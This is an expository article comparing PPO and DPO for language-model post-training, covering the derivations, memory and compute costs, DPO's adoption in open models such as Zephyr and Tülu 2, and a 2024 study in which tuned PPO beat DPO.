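# Ease of Implementation and Performance Ceiling in Choosing Post-Training Methods

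## PPO, DPO, and what ease and ceiling mean

Post-training is all the training a language model gets after pretraining, the long first phase in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text. A pretrained model continues text well, but it does not reliably answer questions or decline dangerous requests. Developers have several post-training methods for making it follow instructions, reason or behave well.

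Much of the debate has been about two methods, proximal policy optimization (PPO) and direct preference optimization (DPO). PPO is a form of reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model produces outputs, receives a numerical reward for each and shifts toward the outputs that earned more. The OpenAI paper *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO for simulated robots and Atari games, and other researchers later applied it to language models. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that a developer can pursue the same goal as PPO without RL, using one loss function that fits in a few lines of code.

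DPO is far easier to run than PPO, and some people suspect that researchers settled on it because it is easy to experiment with, even though RL could have taken them further. This suspicion combines three claims: that ease drove the adoption of DPO, that DPO has a lower performance ceiling, and that the community stayed with it too long. Some of these claims could be true and others false. DPO may have spread because it is easy and still perform as well as RL. Even if its ceiling is lower, it may suit a team that will never get near that ceiling.

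### From example responses to a reward model

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate example responses. Good examples are expensive to write, and people find it easier to say which of two responses is better. So developers take a prompt $x$, sample two responses from the SFT model, and ask a person (or another language model) to mark the better one. The chosen response $y_c$ and the rejected response $y_r$ form a preference pair.

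To turn such labels into numbers, developers train a reward model $r(x,y)$, usually a copy of the SFT model with a new final layer that outputs a single score. They need some assumption about how scores relate to choices, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)$$

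The left side is the probability that a labeller prefers $y_1$, and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to the range between 0 and 1. If the scores are equal, the labeller picks each response half the time. If one response scores 1 point higher, the labeller prefers it 73% of the time, and if it scores 3 points higher, 95% of the time. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 10 to both doesn't change it. The DPO derivation relies on this property. Training the reward model means minimizing $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r))$ averaged over the pairs, which is ordinary binary classification.

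### The objective that PPO and DPO share

Given a reward model, the obvious next step is to train the language model for high scores. In this setting researchers call the language model a policy, $\pi$, meaning a rule that gives each possible response a probability. Pure score-chasing works badly, because the reward model is accurate only for responses like those it has seen, and the policy can drift to strange text that scores well by mistake. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty for drift:

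$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The first term is the expected reward of the policy's own responses. The second is the KL divergence from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally a frozen copy of the SFT model. This divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's responses, and it is zero when the two models agree exactly. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes divergence. Rafailov and colleagues note that the penalty also keeps the policy's responses varied; without it, the policy could collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

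### One PPO update, step by step

PPO works toward this objective by trial and error. A run repeats one cycle hundreds of times, according to *OPPO* (2025), a paper on speeding up that cycle. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) needed about 900 updates in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, a comparison from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) and the University of Washington. Their appendix explains what each update involves.

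The cycle starts with the current policy sampling responses to a batch of prompts, 64 in their main setting, one token at a time. The reward model then scores each finished response, while the reference model computes the probability it would have given each token. Each token receives a small reward or penalty, $-\beta(\log\pi-\log\pi_{\text{ref}})$, and the last token also receives the reward model's score.

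A single score at the end of a long response is a poor guide to which tokens earned it. PPO therefore trains a value model alongside the policy, which predicts from the prompt and a partial response how much reward is still to come. The difference between the reward that arrived and the prediction is the token's advantage. If the value model predicted 0.5 at some point and the response went on to earn 0.9, the next token has an advantage of +0.4, and the update makes it more likely. (In practice Ivison and colleagues use a smoothed version, generalized advantage estimation, which is less noisy.)

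The last step is the clipped update that gives PPO its character. Let $\rho_t$ be the probability of token $t$ under the policy now, divided by its probability under the policy that produced the sample. For each token with advantage $A_t$, PPO maximizes

$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big)$$

with $\epsilon$ typically 0.2. Take a token with an advantage of +1 whose ratio has already risen to 1.5 after some passes over the same batch. The clipped term stays at 1.2, so raising the token's probability further gains nothing. With an advantage of −1 at the same ratio, the minimum is −1.5 and the clip does not apply, so the update still pushes the token down. The asymmetry is deliberate: Schulman and colleagues ignore a change in the ratio only when it would make the objective look better. The value model then gets its own update toward the rewards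 that actually arrived, and the policy writes fresh responses.

Ivison and colleagues made only one pass over each batch because more passes destabilized training. With a single pass, the policy being updated is the same model that generated the samples, so the ratio is 1 and clipping has almost no effect. Some parts of PPO can therefore matter little when training language models, but sampling, scoring and value estimation are still necessary.

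Those steps require four models, which *Efficient RLHF* (2023) lists as the minimum for PPO-based RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback): the policy and value models, which are trained, and the reward and reference models, which are frozen. Trained models need more memory because they store gradients and the optimizer's running averages as well as weights. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) counts 18 bytes per parameter for a trained model and 2 for a frozen one. PPO then needs 18 + 18 + 2 + 2 = 40 bytes per parameter, or about 280 GB when each model has 7 billion parameters. DPO, with one trained model and one frozen, needs 20 bytes, or about 140 GB. This difference can determine whether a small laboratory is able to run an experiment at all. *Efficient RLHF* omits PPO with full fine-tuning "due to its extreme cost" and relies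 on LoRA, a technique that trains small add-on matrices instead of all the weights.

### How DPO removes the reward model

Rafailov and colleagues started from the same objective and asked what its best policy looks like. The derivation takes four steps.

The first is to solve for the optimal policy. For a fixed prompt, dividing the objective by $-\beta$ turns it into the task of minimizing the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})-r/\beta$ over the policy's responses. Apart from a constant, that average is the KL divergence between $\pi$ and the following distribution:

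$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\cdot\frac{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum. This policy reweights the reference model by reward, and each extra $\beta$ of reward multiplies a response's relative probability by $e$, about 2.7. The normalizing term $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Computing it would require scoring every possible response to the prompt, which is infeasible, so the formula alone does not give a training method.

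The second step turns the formula around. Divide a response's probability under some policy by its probability under the reference model, take the logarithm, and call the result the log-ratio, $\ell$. With $\ell^*$ for the log-ratio under the optimal policy, rearranging the formula gives the reward that this policy implies:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\,\ell^*(y)+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The third step substitutes this expression for the reward in the Bradley-Terry formula. In the fourth, the troublesome term disappears. Both responses answer the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same $\beta\log Z(x)$, and Bradley-Terry uses only their difference. What remains is a probability of preference written entirely in terms of a policy and a reference model. Training the policy $\pi_\theta$ to make the observed labels likely gives the DPO loss:

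$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,\ell_\theta(y_c)-\ell_\theta(y_r)\,]\big)$$

averaged over the pairs, where $\ell_\theta$ is the log-ratio under the policy in training. It has the same form as the reward-model loss, with the policy's own log-ratios, multiplied by $\beta$, in place of the scores.

As a hypothetical example, suppose the reference model gives the chosen response a log-probability of −20 and the rejected response −18, so it starts out favoring the rejected one. Let $\beta$ be 0.1, the default used by Rafailov and colleagues.

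| | Chosen: log-probability | Rejected: log-probability | Chosen: log-ratio | Rejected: log-ratio | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start (policy = reference) | −20 | −18 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Policy A | −19 | −21 | +1 | −3 | 0.513 |
| Policy B | −25 | −27 | −5 | −9 | 0.513 |

For policy A, the gap between the log-ratios is 1 − (−3) = 4. Multiplied by $\beta$ it becomes 0.4, $\sigma(0.4)$ is 0.599, and $-\log 0.599$ is 0.513. DPO also weights each pair's gradient by how badly the policy ranks the pair. The weight is 0.5 at the start and 0.40 for policy A. Rafailov and colleagues also tried a simpler method without this weight, which just raised the probability of chosen responses and lowered that of rejected ones, and its summaries broke down into endless repetition of one word.

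Policy B has the same loss as policy A because the loss depends only on the margin between the two log-ratios, yet B is about 150 times less likely than the reference model to write the chosen response. In *Lecture 6* of a course on RLHF and post-training, Lambert points to a real DPO run, on a model with about 1 billion parameters, in which the margin widened while the chosen response's probability drifted down. Probabilities sum to 1, so any probability that both responses lose must go to other text.

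### Why the same optimum need not give the same model

PPO and DPO differ in where their training text comes from. PPO is an online method, which means it learns from responses the current policy has just written. DPO in its original form is offline and learns from preference pairs collected beforehand. The DPO loss can also be used online. *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, in Lambert's textbook, describes variants that sample new responses from the policy during training, label them and apply the loss. Comparing PPO with offline DPO therefore changes both the algorithm and the freshness of the data, and later experiments try to separate the two effects.

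PPO and DPO have the same optimum in theory, so these differences should not matter if the assumptions behind that result hold. The derivation assumes that the policy can represent any distribution and that the reference model gives every response some probability. The labels must also follow the Bradley-Terry model, and there must be enough comparisons to determine the reward of every response that matters, but real preference datasets cover a tiny fraction of possible responses.

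Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C, with reference probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 and true rewards of 1, 0 and −3. With $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy gives them probabilities of about 0.73, 0.27 and 0.01. Suppose also that labellers compare A with B any number of times but never see C. Under the Bradley-Terry model, they prefer A 73% of the time, so the DPO loss is at its minimum whenever A is about 2.7 times as likely as B. Probabilities of 0.585, 0.215 and 0.2 meet that condition, but so do 0.073, 0.027 and 0.9, with which the policy produces the worst response 90% of the time.

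PPO, by contrast, would sample C about one time in five at the start, and the reward model would score it. This illustrates the case for online training. Besta, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) note in *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* that DPO cannot directly explore behavior outside its dataset. But the reward model was trained on the same comparisons, which don't include C, so its score is an extrapolation. If it correctly gives C a low score, PPO can move probability off C, but if the score is wrongly high, PPO moves probability onto C. PPO can also fail to reach its optimum because it works from noisy samples and a value model that is still learning. Rafailov and colleagues argue that a poor baseline of this kind can make training unstable. So although PPO and DPO share an objective, which one gives the better model may depend on the data, the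 reward model and the task.

### Kinds of ease

Ease of implementation means how little code, tuning, hardware and time a method needs to produce a usable result. A method that needs little of one may still need a lot of another.

Lambert's version of the DPO loss takes four lines of code. PPO's central formula is not much longer, but most of the work in writing a working PPO program lies in the many decisions the formula leaves open, such as whether to rescale rewards, how to initialize the value model, and what score to give a response that the length limit cut off. Ivison and colleagues compared their own implementation with four other open ones on eight such decisions and found that only one was the same in all five.

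PPO's sensitivity to its settings adds to that work. Ivison and colleagues list 21 settings for PPO, though some, such as the learning rate, exist for any method. They found that training for more than one pass through the prompts brought no gain and occasionally made the run collapse. DPO has fewer settings but still needs tuning. Rafailov and colleagues used a $\beta$ of 0.1 for most tasks and 0.5 for summarization, whereas Ivison and colleagues found 0.01 best among the values they tried.

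Time per run depends mostly on sampling. A policy must generate tokens one after another, so a long response requires a long sequence of computations that extra hardware cannot shorten. DPO trains on finished responses, whose tokens a model can process in parallel. In the Ai2 experiments, sampling took more than 95% of PPO's training time, and a standard run lasted 60 hours. Besta and colleagues call DPO "SFT-like, but not free", because it still runs the policy and the reference model over every pair. Someone must also generate the responses, but only once. A researcher can then reuse the same pairs for dozens of experiments, whereas every PPO run must generate its own samples.

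DPO also fits existing software. Lambert notes that a standard language-model training program already computes the log-probabilities that the loss needs, so a team that can run SFT can nearly run DPO. PPO needs a fast text generator and a trainer that take turns, with the trainer sending updated weights to the generator. Lambert adds that a developer can compute the reference model's log-probabilities once, store them and drop the model, which he says halves peak memory. The survey attributes only 2 of DPO's 20 bytes per parameter to the reference model, so a saving that large would need a setup where the optimizer uses little memory.

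A method can be easy in one way and hard in another. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), an RL algorithm without a value model, needs the same 20 bytes of memory per parameter as DPO, according to the survey, but it still has to sample several responses per prompt during training. A good open-source PPO library saves its users most of the coding but doesn't shorten the wait for training. Anyone who attributes DPO's spread to ease therefore needs to specify which kind, because a graduate student with one machine faces all of these difficulties, some of which a company with a large engineering staff would hardly notice.

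### Ceiling and budget

A method's performance ceiling is the best result it reaches when data, tuning and compute are ample. Published comparisons nearly always report the score at a fixed budget instead. Two invented learning curves show how much the two can differ. An easy method and a hard method start from the same SFT model, which scores 40 on some benchmark. The easy method has a ceiling of 60 and halves the remaining gap to that ceiling with every 10 units of compute. The hard method has a ceiling of 66 but needs 40 units to halve its gap.

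| Compute spent on one run | Easy method | Hard method |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| 20 | 55.0 | 47.6 |
| 40 | 58.8 | 53.0 |
| 80 | 59.9 | 59.5 |
| 160 | 60.0 | 64.4 |

The curves cross at about 84 units. A researcher who has 160 units and wants to compare eight datasets can spend 20 on each run. At that budget the easy method leads by more than seven points, so it is a reasonable choice. A team that already knows which data it wants and spends all 160 units on one run should choose the hard method, which will finish more than four points ahead. Failed runs and searches for good settings come out of the same budget, so whichever method needs more of them needs a larger budget to overtake the other. If most researchers work to the left of the crossing, their experiments will correctly keep favoring the easy method but won't show where either curve levels off.

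The original PPO paper contains a milder case of the same thing. Schulman and colleagues compared PPO with a simpler RL algorithm and a more complicated one, ACER, on 49 Atari games. PPO came first in 30 games and ACER in 18 when ranked by average reward over all of training, which favors fast learning. ACER led by 28 games to 19 when the ranking used only the last 100 episodes. Even this second measure is a score at a fixed budget, since the experimenters chose when to stop training.

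Researchers have to infer a method's performance ceiling, either by training until the score stops rising or by fitting a curve to shorter runs and estimating where it flattens, as later work on RL for reasoning models does. Either way, they need to know that the method itself caused the plateau. Scores can also level off because the reward model is weak, the prompts have run out or the settings are poor, so a badly tuned run of a hard-to-implement method can be mistaken for evidence of a low ceiling.

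## How DPO spread through open language models in 2023 and 2024

### What the DPO paper tested

Rafailov and colleagues published DPO in late May 2023 and compared it with PPO on three tasks, using models of up to 6 billion parameters. The quality of the PPO baseline varied greatly between tasks.

DPO's results were strongest in the sentiment task, where GPT-2-large had to continue the opening words of a film review in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier supplied both the preference labels and the final scores, so Rafailov and colleagues knew the true reward, which is rarely possible. They sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings and trained each method several times with different settings, for 22 runs in all. DPO earned more reward than PPO at every level of KL divergence from the reference model. It even beat a version of PPO that received the true reward instead of a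 learned one. They also gave PPO proper attention, rescaling the rewards and tuning the settings themselves in addition to running a public library's version.

The summarization task used Reddit posts and GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. GPT-4 compared each summary with a human-written one and preferred DPO's 61% of the time and PPO's 57%. When human judges compared the two methods directly, they chose DPO's summary 58% of the time, though any two judges agreed on only 65% of those comparisons. On news articles, which neither model had seen in training, DPO's summaries beat the human-written ones 36% of the time and PPO's did 26% of the time. Rafailov and colleagues describe tuning PPO only for the sentiment task, and they did not meaningfully tune DPO's $\beta$ for summaries, so more work on either method could have changed the four-point gap on Reddit posts.

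The dialogue task had no working PPO baseline. Rafailov and colleagues downloaded a PPO model that another group had trained on the same data, but they found no prompt or sampling temperature at which it beat the untuned Pythia-2.8B. As a rough proxy for PPO, they used best-of-128 sampling, which draws 128 responses from a fine-tuned model and keeps the one that a reward model scores highest. DPO matched or beat this compute-intensive method, which is a good result but weak evidence of how DPO compares with a working PPO run.

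So researchers had good reason to try DPO, but not yet to conclude that it was the better method for a large, general-purpose chat model.

### Zephyr and Tülu 2

Adoption was slow at first. Lambert recalls in his later course that many groups were then struggling to reproduce RLHF in the open, and that most open models described as "aligned" had only been through SFT. There were exceptions, such as StableVicuna, which used PPO in April 2023. In *Life after DPO*, a guest lecture at Stanford, Lambert (2024) names it as the first open RLHF model. But for most open projects, the realistic alternative to DPO was probably no preference training, rather than PPO.

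The first DPO model to attract wide attention was Zephyr-beta, released in October 2023 by Hugging Face, which hosts open models and maintains TRL, a widely used post-training library. In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) started from Mistral 7B, a strong small model, and ran SFT on about 200,000 dialogues generated by GPT-3.5. They then applied DPO to UltraFeedback, a dataset of 64,000 prompts, each with four responses rated by GPT-4. For each prompt, they used the top-rated response as the chosen one and a random one of the other three as the rejected one. No human labelled any of the data, and the policy did not generate text during training. A run typically took two to four hours on 16 Nvidia A100 GPUs.

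Many people credit the breakthrough to the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. Zephyr's was $5\times10^{-7}$. In *RLHF progress*, a November 2023 post in the Interconnects newsletter, Lambert called this low enough to confuse many practitioners, whose usual default of $3\times10^{-4}$ is 600 times higher. But the appendix of the DPO paper already contained a nearly correct value, since Rafailov and colleagues had used a default of $10^{-6}$, only twice Zephyr's rate. Anyone who reused a rate from SFT would still have set it too high, because Zephyr's own SFT rate was 40 times its DPO rate. Lambert also suspected that something about UltraFeedback suited DPO.

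Zephyr scored 7.34 on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers from 1 to 10. Meta's Llama-2-Chat, an RLHF model with ten times as many parameters, scored 6.86, and Xwin-LM 7B, one of the few open models trained with PPO, scored 6.19. These models also differed in their starting points and data, so the ranking can't show that DPO beats PPO. Tunstall and colleagues learned more about DPO's contribution by training Mistral 7B in several ways. The right-hand column gives the win rate on AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 compares answers with those of an older OpenAI model.

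| Training of Mistral 7B | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| DPO without SFT | 4.76 | 30.8% |
| SFT | 6.64 | 85.7% |
| SFT, then more SFT on top-rated responses | 6.19 | 78.5% |
| SFT, then DPO for one pass over the data | 7.00 | 86.1% |
| SFT, then DPO for three passes (final Zephyr) | 7.34 | 90.6% |

One pass of DPO raised Zephyr's score by 0.36 points on MT-Bench but by only 0.4 percentage points on AlpacaEval, well within the stated uncertainty of about 1.2. The gain was clearer after three passes. By then the model ranked the training pairs almost perfectly, which is normally a symptom of overfitting, but its benchmark scores had not suffered. These scores call for some caution because GPT-4 both labelled the training data and judged the answers, and Tunstall and colleagues acknowledge that it favors models trained on its output. They also found Zephyr much weaker than commercial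 models in math and coding.

Tülu 2, from Ai2 and the University of Washington, followed a month later. *Camels in a Changing Climate* (Ivison, Wang et al., 2023) applied DPO to a Llama 2 model with 70 billion parameters, the largest public DPO run to that point. The team copied Zephyr's settings, and Lambert, a co-author of both papers, wrote that it was the first time in his career that a first run had worked. Training took about seven days on a 512-core TPU system according to the paper, or several weeks according to Lambert's post. The AlpacaEval win rate rose from 86.6% to 95.1% and the MT-Bench score from 7.49 to 7.89.

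However, the average over seven benchmarks fell from 73.8 to 72.1. Most of the loss came from a multilingual test, where the score dropped from 53.6 to 35.8, perhaps because the training data was mostly English. Xwin-LM 70B, which used PPO, stayed slightly ahead on AlpacaEval with 95.8%, though its answers were longer and GPT-4 tends to score longer answers higher. Ivison and colleagues left a comparison with PPO at this scale to future work. Tülu 2 was important because a nonprofit and a university had carried out preference training on a 70-billion-parameter model by reusing a published recipe.

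### Variants and the extent of adoption

In Lambert's account, these models "opened the floodgates" of post-training research, much of which modified the DPO loss. IPO (identity preference optimization), from Google DeepMind, replaces the logistic loss with a squared loss that targets a fixed margin between the two responses, so pushing them further apart does not improve the loss. Conservative DPO assumes that some of the labels are wrong. ORPO and SimPO, both from 2024, remove the reference model, so training needs even less memory and compute.

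Such changes were often one line long, and shared software made them easy to try. Zephyr had been trained with TRL's DPO code, and by early December 2023 both TRL and the original DPO code included IPO. That month Archit Sharma, a co-author of the DPO paper, posted a comparison of DPO, IPO and conservative DPO that found little difference between them, as early tests of IPO had suggested. Later controlled tests examined these variants more carefully. By March 2025 there were enough variants to warrant a review. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes DPO as much simpler to implement and more stable to train.

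It is harder to tell how common DPO became. Lambert lists Zephyr, Tülu 2 and 3, Meta's Llama 3 Instruct and Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B among the popular models that used DPO or a variant, so both large companies and small laboratories adopted it. But the list covers only prominent users and doesn't include the total number of new models, so we can't use it to estimate DPO's share of them, or how many groups tried DPO and gave up.

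### The reasons people gave

DPO's users mentioned ease in nearly everything they wrote about choosing it. The Tülu 2 paper is the most explicit, explaining that the team chose DPO "due to the simplicity of its implementation". Tunstall and colleagues stressed that Zephyr needed only hours of training, with no human annotation or sampling. In Interconnects, Lambert stressed how little code DPO needed, and wrote that many groups had badly wanted it to work because they would then not need a reward model. By his estimate, the data for a sufficiently general reward model costs on the order of millions of dollars.

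He also reported that he had not yet heard of a commercial model trained with DPO, and that he knew of at least one company that had tried it and decided against it. This is roughly what one would expect if DPO's main appeal was that it was easy to implement, since a company that already had a reward model and a working RL system had less to gain from a method that needed neither.

In *Do we need RL for RLHF?*, published on Interconnects in early December, Lambert wrote that it seemed "up to chance" that the breakthrough models had used DPO, though he thought DPO's simplicity and the timing of UltraFeedback had helped. He attributed the success of Zephyr and Tülu 2 to data and the search for good settings, not to the choice of algorithm. Some PPO models were strong too, but PPO was so tricky to work with that nobody in the open community knew its limits.

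By then people were arguing publicly, mostly on Twitter, about whether to use DPO or PPO. Raj Ammanabrolu, a professor who had worked on RLHF, argued that DPO is poorly suited to early training on real data because it lacks exploration and an explicit reward. Sasha Rush, a co-author of the Zephyr paper, asked whether PPO was "inherently necessary." Experiments were too few and too uneven to settle the question. Nvidia's researchers had reported a slight advantage for PPO on MT-Bench and a few other tests, but their DPO learning rate was $9\times10^{-6}$, or 18 times Zephyr's. A poorly tuned baseline for either method can make the other look better.

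In the Stanford lecture of May 2024, Lambert predicted that there would be more DPO models than anything else because DPO was extremely simple to implement and scaled well with existing software. Later in the lecture, he previewed his team's early results from comparing DPO and PPO at Ai2, saying "PPO gets the best model, but we don't know why".

### Starling and SLiC-HF

In late 2023, a small academic team at Berkeley chose online RL over DPO for its Starling model, even though DPO was easier to implement. *Starling LM 7B alpha* (Zhu, 2023) presents the model as a research preview built with RL from AI feedback. The team started from OpenChat 3.5, another 7-billion-parameter model, and collected a new dataset of responses ranked by GPT-4. In a passage that Interconnects quotes, the team reports that DPO brought no significant improvement over OpenChat in a preliminary experiment. Online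 methods gave strong results once the team had found good settings, and it trained the released model with advantage-induced policy alignment, an online RL algorithm. The model scored 8.09 on MT-Bench, above every model at the time except OpenAI's GPT-4 models.

This result may not generalize because, as the team explained, OpenChat had already been trained offline on response quality, and another offline method may have had little left to add. The DPO experiment was also preliminary and may not have included much tuning. The team suggested using offline methods such as DPO to build a strong initial model and online RL to improve it further. Still, Starling shows that a small group could carry out online RL when the easier method did not work well enough.

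SLiC-HF raises the opposite problem, because it offered much the same convenience and few people took it up. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, a paper from Google, described it twelve days before the DPO paper appeared. For a chosen response $y_c$, a rejected response $y_r$ and an example response $y_{\text{ref}}$, the loss is

$$\max\big(0,\;\delta-\log\pi(y_c)+\log\pi(y_r)\big)-\lambda\log\pi(y_{\text{ref}})$$

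The first term falls to zero once the log-probability of the chosen response exceeds that of the rejected one by $\delta$. The second is the ordinary SFT loss, weighted by $\lambda$, and it keeps the model near its starting point without a reference model in memory. Training needs about a quarter of the memory that PPO uses for model weights. Zhao and colleagues recommended the simplest version, which trains directly on existing pairs, for "quick experimentation".

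On the same Reddit summarization task that Rafailov and colleagues used, human judges preferred a SLiC-HF model with under a billion parameters to OpenAI's 6-billion-parameter PPO model 66% of the time. This version of SLiC-HF was harder to implement than DPO because it needed a separate 11-billion-parameter ranking model to compare summaries sampled from the model after SFT. Zhao and colleagues also tried a simpler version that trained directly on existing preference pairs, but it was less dependable. Its summaries kept getting longer, and they had to use the ranking model to decide which checkpoint to keep.

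Lambert says only that SLiC-HF "did not catch on due to a combination of factors", and adds that it is always hard to disentangle why researchers adopt one method over another. DPO had an elegant derivation from the standard RLHF objective and a few lines of code that anyone could copy. After October 2023 it also had Zephyr, whose creators released their code, processed data and tutorials. SLiC-HF had results for one family of models on one summarization dataset. We can only guess which of these differences mattered most, but ease of implementation alone can't explain the outcome. DPO's early success also made it easier to use later, since newcomers in 2024 could start from settings that others had already found.

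### What cheap runs are worth

The best argument for an easy method is that its users can try more things. A simple calculation with hypothetical numbers shows how far this can compensate for a worse average result.

Suppose an RL run costs four times as much as a DPO run, so a team can afford either 16 DPO runs or 4 RL runs, from which it keeps the best. The runs differ in data and settings, and each method's scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$. On average, the best of 16 runs scores about $1.77s$ above the mean and the best of 4 about $1.03s$ above it, so the extra runs add about $0.74s$ to the expected best score. If $s$ is 1 benchmark point and the average score is 60.0 for DPO and 60.5 for RL, the expected best score is about 61.8 with DPO and 61.5 with RL. The team therefore does better with DPO, despite its lower average. If RL's average were 61.0, its expected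 best score would be about 62.0 and the team should choose RL.

The advantage of extra runs shrinks as budgets grow. With the same fourfold difference in cost, 4 runs against 1 gives an advantage of $1.03s$, 16 against 4 gives $0.74s$, and 64 against 16 gives only about $0.58s$. Cheap runs would therefore help teams with the smallest budgets most. The benefit also depends on $s$ staying the same. If the gap between the methods widens with model size but the spread between runs does not, extra runs will eventually fail to close it. RL may also have a wider spread because it is more sensitive to its settings. If its standard deviation were about 1.7 times DPO's, the best of 4 RL runs would be as far above the RL mean as the best of 16 DPO runs is above the DPO mean, and the extra DPO runs would not offset any of the gap between the methods.

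Measurement noise is a further problem because it reduces the gain from picking the highest-scoring model. If half of the variance in scores reflects real differences between models and half is luck in the evaluation, the winner's true quality is only half as far above the mean as its score suggests, and the gain from the extra tries falls from $0.74s$ to $0.37s$. If the differences are all noise, picking the best of 16 gains nothing. In 2023, for example, the Zephyr team trained models for different numbers of passes and released the one with the highest score. Lambert wrote in Interconnects that differences of that size on MT-Bench were often thought to be noise, and that such quick decisions were common in research labs.

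The calculation also underestimates the value of cheap runs because it treats each one as independent of the others. Researchers use what they learn from a failed run to choose a better one next, and they can apply what they learn about the data even after they change algorithms. A team could use DPO to compare datasets and then spend the rest of its budget on one RL run.

### How far motive is established

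The first of the three claims, that ease drove adoption, has good support. The Tülu 2 team gave simplicity as its reason for choosing DPO before anyone knew how the debate would turn out, which makes that statement more reliable than a later recollection. But much of the remaining testimony comes from one person, Lambert, who helped build both Zephyr and Tülu 2. He knew firsthand why those teams chose DPO, but he may not have known why researchers elsewhere did. He also gave chance and data part of the credit.

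The suspicion about DPO also requires that people kept using it when they could have done better with RL. There is little evidence of this from 2023, since early adopters had no convincing demonstration that PPO was better and often had no working PPO system to use instead. The 2024 lecture is stronger evidence, but its forecast that others will prefer the simple method doesn't establish why they did. Counts of the methods listed in model documentation, grouped by each team's resources, would be more informative. If ease was the main cause, DPO's share should be highest among teams with little hardware and should fall as RL software improves.

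## The Tsinghua comparison of 2024, in which carefully tuned PPO beat DPO

By early 2024, industry and academia seemed to disagree about DPO. The best-known commercial assistants, ChatGPT and Claude, were trained using RL with a reward model, while DPO and similar methods held many of the top results on academic benchmarks. The companies also had more data and larger models, so the comparison wasn't clean, but it raised the possibility that academic researchers were running PPO badly. In April 2024, a Tsinghua University team made that case in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu et al., 2024). The paper argued that DPO has a weakness PPO lacks, and that PPO does much better after three changes to the usual setup. With those changes, their PPO runs beat DPO in dialogue, safety and programming.

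### A response that nobody compared

Xu and colleagues prove that every policy PPO can produce from a preference dataset also minimizes the DPO loss, but that PPO cannot produce some of the policies that minimize it. "PPO" here means the exact optimum of the KL-penalized objective, under a reward model that fits the labels as well as possible, so a real training run may produce a different policy.

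The first half follows from the derivation of DPO, because the DPO loss of a reward model's optimal policy equals the reward model's own loss on the labels. If no other reward model fits the labels better, no policy can have a lower DPO loss.

For the second half, one example is enough. It resembles the earlier one with responses A, B and C, except that the reference model never produces the third response. The dataset is a single pair, in which the labeller preferred $y_1$ to $y_2$, and the reference model gives those two equal probability, so the DPO loss reduces to

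$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi(y_2)}\right)$$

This approaches its minimum of zero as $\pi(y_2)$ goes to zero, even if $\pi(y_1)$ is small.

| | $y_1$ (chosen) | $y_2$ (rejected) | $y_3$ (never compared) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| PPO's optimum | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| One of DPO's solutions | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |

The policy in the last row has a minimal loss, yet 90% of the time it writes a response that no labeller saw and the reference model would never produce. In a talk at the ICML conference, Xu and colleagues added a bad reward model to the example, which scores $y_1$ at 1, $y_2$ at 0 and the unseen $y_3$ at 10. PPO still avoids $y_3$, because any probability on it would make the ratio $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and therefore the KL penalty, infinite.

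### When the reference model rules nothing out

The proof depends on that zero probability. A language model computes its token probabilities with a softmax function, whose outputs are always positive, so it gives every possible response a nonzero probability. The derivation of DPO also assumes that every response has a nonzero probability, so the counterexample lies outside the case for which Rafailov and colleagues claimed equivalence.

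Suppose instead that the reference model gives $y_3$ a probability of one in a million, and that $\beta$ is 0.1. The optimal policy multiplies each reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, so it makes $y_3$ nine times as likely as $y_1$ when

$$r(y_3)-r(y_1)=0.1\times\ln\left(\frac{9\times 0.5}{10^{-6}}\right)\approx 1.5$$

So if a reward model overrates $y_3$ by a point and a half, PPO's optimum is the same bad policy. The reward model from the talk scores $y_3$ nine points above $y_1$. With that gap, the optimum would put nearly all the probability on $y_3$ even if the reference model gave it only $10^{-30}$. A larger $\beta$ protects better. With $\beta=1$ and a reference probability of one in a million, the optimum under the same reward model gives $y_3$ about 1%.

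A real PPO run would probably do better than this calculation suggests, because it would never sample a response with a probability of $10^{-30}$, so the mistaken reward for that response would never affect training. But this protection comes from the limits of sampling rather than from the theorem.

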